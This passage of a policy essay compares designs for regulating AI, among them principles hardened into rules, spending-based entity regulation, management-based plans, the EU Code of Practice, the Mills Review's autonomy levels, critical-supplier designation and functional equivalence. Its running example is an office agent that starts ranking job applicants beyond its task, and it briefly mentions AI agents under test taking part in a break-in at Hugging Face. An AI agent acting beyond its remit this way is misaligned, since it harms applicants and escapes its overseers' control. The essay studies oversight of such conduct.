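Regulators could publish more of their reasoning. A standards committee could record who proposed each change, who employed them and what evidence they gave. A supervisor enforcing an outcome duty could publish anonymised decisions, such as why it accepted one employer's checks on its agent and rejected another's. Publishing these decisions would let outsiders compare firms, though it might expose trade secrets and make firms less frank. Giving researchers confidential access would avoid some of these problems. The study of American bank examiners was possible only because researchers could use ratings that banks and supervisors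 keep confidential.

Publication helps only if somebody reads the documents, so there is a case for paying people to represent the public. Britain has a statutory panel that represents consumers of financial services, and an AI regulator could fund a similar one for people affected by AI, such as job applicants. The panel would probably be most useful on standards committees, where the work takes years and companies pay their own staff to attend. For outcome duties, it would also need to see a sample of individual decisions, since it could not join every meeting between a firm and its supervisor. The regulator should not be able to cut the panel's budget in response to criticism.

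Rotating supervisors between firms would give them less time to absorb one firm's outlook, but the teams they left would lose their knowledge of the firm. The FSA's supervision of HBOS shows the risk, because the team was inexperienced and its managers kept changing. A new AI authority with few experts would therefore be safer keeping its teams in place and having an outsider review their main judgements.

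The evidence on using more than one supervisor is better. American state and federal supervisors used to oversee the same bank at the same time, but later began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks in the two years before and after the switch with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Once the supervisors alternated, banks received more lenient ratings and held slightly less capital, though they also had slightly lower running costs. Ratings probably became more lenient because the stricter supervisor had prevailed when both were present. When they took turns, a state supervisor could partly undo a federal downgrade at the next examination.

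A second supervisor is therefore most useful if it can act without waiting for its turn or for the first supervisor's consent. It is less useful if firms can choose between the two. Banks can change their charter, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were. With the office agent, a data protection authority could order the employer to stop an unlawful ranking even if the AI authority had accepted the supplier's tests. The employer would have to deal with two regulators, but the supplier could not protect the agent by persuading only one.

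## Proposals that combine tiers with outcome duties

Lawmakers can use a fixed category to decide which firms an AI law covers and a broad duty to decide what those firms must achieve. Most current proposals do some version of this, but they differ in how much they settle in advance and who works out the rest.

### Start with principles and harden them later

The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to regulate before such standards exist. The plan covers only developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The law would first impose high-level principles, such as a requirement to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor each developer's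 compliance, while governments urgently recruited people able to judge the results. As good practice emerged, regulators would replace more of the principles with specific rules.

Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators could investigate and order changes, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices.

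Some requirements could be exact from the start. Schuett and colleagues assessed nine safety practices, including these six:

| Requirement | How exact at first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite exact | Officials know what to ask for, and developers have reasons to withhold it |
| Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws | Fairly exact | Established "bug bounty" programmes supply the norms |
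| Security against theft of the model | In between | Security agencies know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are new |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Broad | Best practice does not exist yet |
| Preventing misuse | Broad | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | Broad | Nobody fully understands the risks |

These judgements date from 2024, so a legislature using the method today would have to make them afresh.

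The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that if some of these are wrong, more detailed rules might be better. One assumption is that a regulator can judge a developer's safety practices more easily than it can write rules for them. The HBOS stress test suggests that this is true, but that a regulator can still judge badly. A competent reader could have spotted the test's flaws without knowing how to design a better one, but the FSA's supervisors, who had no training in assessing such tests, accepted it.

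Another assumption is that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They also have an advantage in "elicitation", getting a model to show everything it can do, because this may require inside knowledge of the model. German banks also knew more about their borrowers than supervisors did, and they underestimated the risk of default when a low estimate saved them capital. Developers have a similar reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities if finding one would force them to delay a release. Schuett and colleagues recognise that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but they are unsure whether this favours rules or principles. This difference at least supports their proposal that independent testers should examine the models too.

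The plan from Schuett and colleagues has no test for deciding when a principle should become a rule. A principle could stay vague for years, or informal guidance could harden into rules without public debate, as happened under the FSA. A law could address this by requiring the regulator to publish a yearly list of principles that are ready to become rules. Firms that want certainty will still object to the wait. Schuett and colleagues reply that the few frontier developers are rich enough to cope with it, which is probably true, but a small software house would not be. Regulation can also develop in the opposite order, as it did when American nuclear regulators began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles.

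### Regulate the large developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes regulating the developer itself. Its sample text covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The firm's duties would extend to everything it does that creates frontier risks, including how it vets staff, protects its algorithms and uses unreleased models internally.

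They prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on training computation, because training computation has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Models of this kind also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, which a threshold for training computation does not count. It is also unclear whether "training" includes, for example, failed runs or the computation used to produce artificial training data.

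Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject a trigger based on dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose them. They object to regulating uses because the law ends up covering trivial ones. Under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a fair criticism of the bill's drafting but a weaker one of regulating uses, since a narrower definition of a "decision" would have avoided the problem.

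The break-in at Hugging Face is the best argument for basing a company's duties on its spending. OpenAI was still testing the agents involved, and they had no intended purpose that fell within any tier. Under a spending trigger, OpenAI would have owed duties throughout the test, whether or not it planned to sell the agents.

Developers might try to evade the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. A developer with a budget of $1.5 billion, for example, could put $800 million in one company and $700 million in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue convincingly that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

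They have a weaker answer to the objection that cheaper models may also become dangerous, and admit that they have no "very good answer" to how the law should deal with developers behind the frontier. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a firm spending $900 million four years from now would still be exempt, though its money would buy as much computation as $3.6 billion buys today. As prices fall, a trigger based on computation covers more small firms, while one based on spending exempts increasingly capable models. A law could use both, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly does by basing its heaviest duties on a model's training computation and the developer's revenue.

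The proposal leaves open what the covered firms would have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe requirements ranging from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Their trigger would fit well with the principles Schuett and colleagues recommend, but neither proposal does much to address software companies that turn a model into an office agent.

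### Make firms plan and prove their own controls

Management-based regulation, which the American law professor Cary Coglianese has done much to define, could cover that software house and its customers. Under this approach, the law requires a firm to study the risks of its own activity, write a plan to control them, follow the plan and keep evidence that it did. It does not prescribe particular safeguards or a maximum level of harm. Food safety law works largely this way. A canning factory has to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record its measurements for inspectors.

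This approach suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators find harm hard to measure, as in AI. For example, an employer that uses an AI agent for office work might identify the risk that the agent starts choosing between job applicants. It could plan to compare the interview list with the applications every week and stop the agent if anyone has been left out without a reason. The employer would break the law if it had no plan, had an obviously inadequate one or didn't follow the one it had. A regulator could prove any of these without finding an applicant who had suffered discrimination.

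Reed and colleagues similarly conclude that regulators may not know enough about autonomous AI to prescribe safeguards for a whole industry, and may have to rely on each firm to devise its own. The main weakness they identify in this approach is that when nobody can predict what an agent will do, designing safeguards is "largely a matter of informed guesswork". The canning factory can design its safeguards with more confidence, because scientists know what temperature kills the bacteria. Firms may also be reluctant to pay for measures that might not satisfy the regulator.

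Experience in finance suggests that a regulator must be able to check a firm's plan against something the firm does not control. HBOS's supervisors accepted a stress test that the bank had produced itself. For the office agent, an independent test could compare how often the same application succeeds under different surnames. Lawmakers could require that test in every employer's plan, as a simple backstop like the Basel floor under banks' own models.

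### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act's code for general-purpose models already combines tiers with outcome duties. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The code, finalised in July 2025, turns this broad duty into a series of steps for the providers that sign it.

A provider first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risk. For each model, it identifies the risks, which must include loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then tests the model and compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself, mainly by capability. If the risk is acceptable, the provider can go ahead. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release.

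Suppose a provider sets two tiers of cyberattack capability. A model in the lower tier can save an experienced hacker time, and one in the higher tier can break into a well-defended network by itself. The provider decides in advance what safeguards each tier needs, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do.

These tiers differ from those in the rest of the Act because they sort models by ability and the provider sets the boundaries. Providers can therefore update them for new science faster than legislators could update a list in a statute. But a provider could place the boundary of a demanding tier just above the expected abilities of its next model. The Code limits this by requiring tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Providers don't have to use the same boundaries, so the AI Office has to judge whether each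 provider's are strict enough.

The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, lists four jobs they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the controls work. The people who do these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements resemble Britain's rules for senior managers, but the Code does not make anyone personally liable.

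Under Article 55 of the Act, only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity. Until such a standard is available, a provider may rely on a code drawn up under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance. Signing the Code does not create the presumption, although some commentators think it does. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Signing therefore mainly gives a provider a clearer idea of what evidence officials will expect.

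Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation, but they also note that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act itself. Model providers helped draft the Code, so some of these measures may have been included because they matched what providers already did. The larger gap concerns agents, because the Code will usually not bind a software company that builds an office agent on somebody else's model.

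### Grade the evidence by autonomy

Britain has no general AI statute, so its financial regulators apply their existing duties to AI. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine whether this approach would still work as firms and consumers delegated more to AI agents. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that the framework is sound but will come under strain. The review drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

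Mills describes five levels of autonomy by what the human does. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. At the third level, which Mills calls "consultant", AI makes recommendations and a person decides. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer only monitors AI that acts within set limits. The existing rules come under pressure at different levels:

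| Rules | Where difficulties begin | First clear pressure point |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' personal responsibility | Approver | Observer |
| Consumer Duty | Approver | Observer |
| Operational resilience (keeping important services running) | Operator | Approver |
| The perimeter (which activities need FCA authorisation) | Collaborator | Consultant |

If a bank's agent recommends a savings account and the customer accepts, the bank can show what the customer saw and agreed to. If the agent instead moves the customer's money every night, the bank cannot easily show that the customer understood thousands of small decisions, and Mills doubts that one-time consent would be enough. He recommends work on a standard for agents' authority to act, with limits that others can verify and the customer can revoke. For example, a customer might let an agent move up to £500 a day between her own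 accounts but never borrow.

This in effect adds tiers to an outcome duty. The bank must always act to deliver good outcomes, but its regulator expects more evidence as the agent becomes more autonomous. That addresses the criticism that tiers based on purpose ignore what an agent can do. It also creates a new boundary that banks could exploit. An employee who approves three hundred of an agent's decisions an hour would formally count as an approver while barely observing what the agent does, so the FCA would have to check how much time people spend on each approval.

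Mills reports that no firm wanted to change the rules on senior managers' accountability. This is weak evidence that the rules will work for agents, since firms may prefer obligations they know how to manage. Mills also says he "was proud to help build" the FCA's approach through the Consumer Duty, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His account of where the rules will come under strain is more persuasive because he has an interest in defending the approach.

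The most urgent difficulty is at the regulatory perimeter. In Mills's research, about 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommends that the FCA review such tools within three to six months of his report, by early January 2027 at the latest. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a law firm's summary, states that the FCA will do this, but Mills left the decision to the FCA's board and executives. According to the same summary, the FCA is expected to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

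Mills also wants the FCA to use AI to monitor many firms at once, with human supervisors deciding whether to intervene. A small change in a widely used model might cause a few odd refusals at each of twenty lenders, and no single lender would see the pattern. But if the FCA's software ran on the same model, it might miss the same errors. The FCA would need at least some monitoring tools that did not depend on the models its firms were using.

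### Stress tests and critical suppliers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial authorities of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, which 75% of British financial firms were using, according to *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026). The committee had received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud providers (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the government to designate critical AI and cloud suppliers, both by the end of 2026.

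A stress test would look for failures that many firms share. Supervisors might ask ten banks what they would do if their main AI supplier failed for three days. Each could have a sensible plan to switch suppliers, but the test might reveal that all ten had chosen the same backup, which could not serve them all at once. The HBOS case suggests that supervisors should also make the banks try the switch.

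Britain's regime for critical third parties applies to suppliers themselves. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in the system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. The committee complained that the Treasury had designated no suppliers in more than a year, according to CoinGeek's *UK AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*. In July, Reed and colleagues still expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026.

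Designation would help if a supplier's service stopped, but much less if the service kept running and treated people unfairly. A model that wrongly refused loans to the self-employed might never threaten financial stability. Mills therefore suggests that the FCA ask the government for wider powers over suppliers.

The authorities' replies came out on 16 April (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). The Treasury agreed with the committee that safe adoption offered significant opportunities to consumers and the economy (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the "wait and see" description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She has since warned, however, that regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply to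 every technology alike remain sufficient as AI improves (Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*).

### Reach suppliers through their customers

A regulator can also influence suppliers without regulating them. Reed and colleagues point to the FCA's outsourcing rules, under which a financial firm must make sure its supplier discloses problems that could affect the service, co-operates with the regulator and gives access to relevant data and premises. IT suppliers began to offer contracts written for finance because their customers needed these terms.

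A regulator could do something similar for the office agent by telling employers to obtain a list of known failures, notice before the supplier changes the model, and records of any selection the agent makes. This guidance would not bind the supplier, but it would make a refusal harder to justify to customers who all needed the same terms. It would partly solve the problem of divided knowledge, where the supplier knows the agent's faults and the employer knows how it is used, but it could not help with faults that nobody has found. Reed and colleagues also expect suppliers to resist promising how an unpredictable agent will behave.

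Regulating suppliers directly avoids the bargaining, but most large AI suppliers to British firms are American, and the US government may object to British supervision. If many countries extended their rules to the same supplier, the rules could also conflict. Reed and colleagues consider this less serious in finance, where regulators already co-ordinate closely, than in areas such as online speech.

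They suggest that large AI providers might have to analyse system-wide risks themselves, because regulators may lack the expertise. This is the least convincing of their options. The providers would assess dangers that their own products create, and regulators would become more dependent on them, contrary to Ford's condition that regulators be independent of the industry. Microsoft, which funded the study, is a large supplier of AI. A regulator could require the providers' data and still pay for its own analysis.

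Reed and colleagues also want agents to be supervised while they are running, because reviewers may be unable to work out months later what an agent did. Reviewers would have live access to the agent's logs and test results, a clear way to raise an alarm and possibly the power to suspend it. Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that occasional oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise agents and intervene. With the office agent, software could alert someone as soon as the agent opened the applications folder, before it rejected anyone. Live monitoring would also collect a lot of information about staff and applicants, so the law would have to limit who could see it and for how long.

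### Treat the same function alike

Philipp Paech of LSE proposes that regulators treat two activities alike if they do the same thing and create the same risks, regardless of their legal form, name or technology. This principle, which he calls functional equivalence, would let a regulator close a gap in the rules by administrative decision, without waiting for a new statute.

The test targets regulatory arbitrage. An office agent that ranks job applicants under the label "inbox sorting" has the same effect on them as a recruitment tool, so it would carry the same duties. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends a particular pension based on a customer's savings and age does much of what a regulated adviser does. Mills found that regulated firms complain that they cannot offer such personalised help while AI platforms outside the regulatory perimeter can.

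Someone still has to decide when two activities are equivalent. A chatbot provider could argue that it earns no commission and therefore poses different risks from an adviser. The test also works only if regulators are willing to use it. American regulators could have treated banks' liquidity guarantees like the credit guarantees they resembled, but in 2004 they allowed a much lower capital requirement for the liquidity guarantees. Firms would also have less notice of their duties if a regulator could extend a category by analogy. Publishing each decision and applying it only to later conduct would reduce that unfairness.

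Paech adds that authorities should prepare for emergencies. He contrasts the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008, when officials improvised, with that of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when they followed procedures they had already prepared. Mills makes a related recommendation for AI incidents that affect several firms. An emergency plan for a widely used agent would need to specify who can order the supplier to withdraw it and how customers would carry on without it.

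The table compares the main proposals. Most of the ways it lists for firms to avoid the rules are predictions, because few regulators have yet enforced any of these designs against an AI firm.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | How it changes | Evidence of breach | Main route of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles first | Developing a frontier system | The developer | Regulators turn principles into rules | An inadequate safety case or weak practices | Persuading the regulator that weak practices are adequate |
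| Entity-based regulation | High spending on AI research | The large developer | Lawmakers or regulators adjust the threshold | Depends on the duties chosen, such as a missing disclosure | Staying below the threshold |
| Management-based regulation | Running a risky activity | The firm that runs it | The firm revises its plan | A missing, inadequate or ignored plan | Writing a plan that only looks good to inspectors |
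| EU Code of Practice | Providing a model with systemic risk, for signatories | The model provider | Providers update their frameworks and officials review the Code | Test results, reports and departures from the framework | Setting lenient capability tiers |
| Duties graded by autonomy | Carrying on a regulated financial activity | The firm and its senior managers | The FCA issues guidance | Poor customer outcomes or no evidence of reasonable steps | Nominal human approval, or working outside the perimeter |
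| Critical third parties | Designation by the Treasury | The supplier | The Treasury designates more suppliers | Missing self-assessments or poor resilience tests | Lobbying against designation |
| Supply-chain contracts | Buying AI for a regulated activity | The customer, and the supplier by contract | Regulators revise guidance and firms revise contracts | Missing terms or withheld information | Agreeing vague terms |
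| Functional equivalence | Doing the same thing, with the same risks, as a regulated activity | Whoever carries on the activity | Regulators decide new cases | A comparison of what the products do and whom they affect | Adding a small difference and claiming that the risk has changed |
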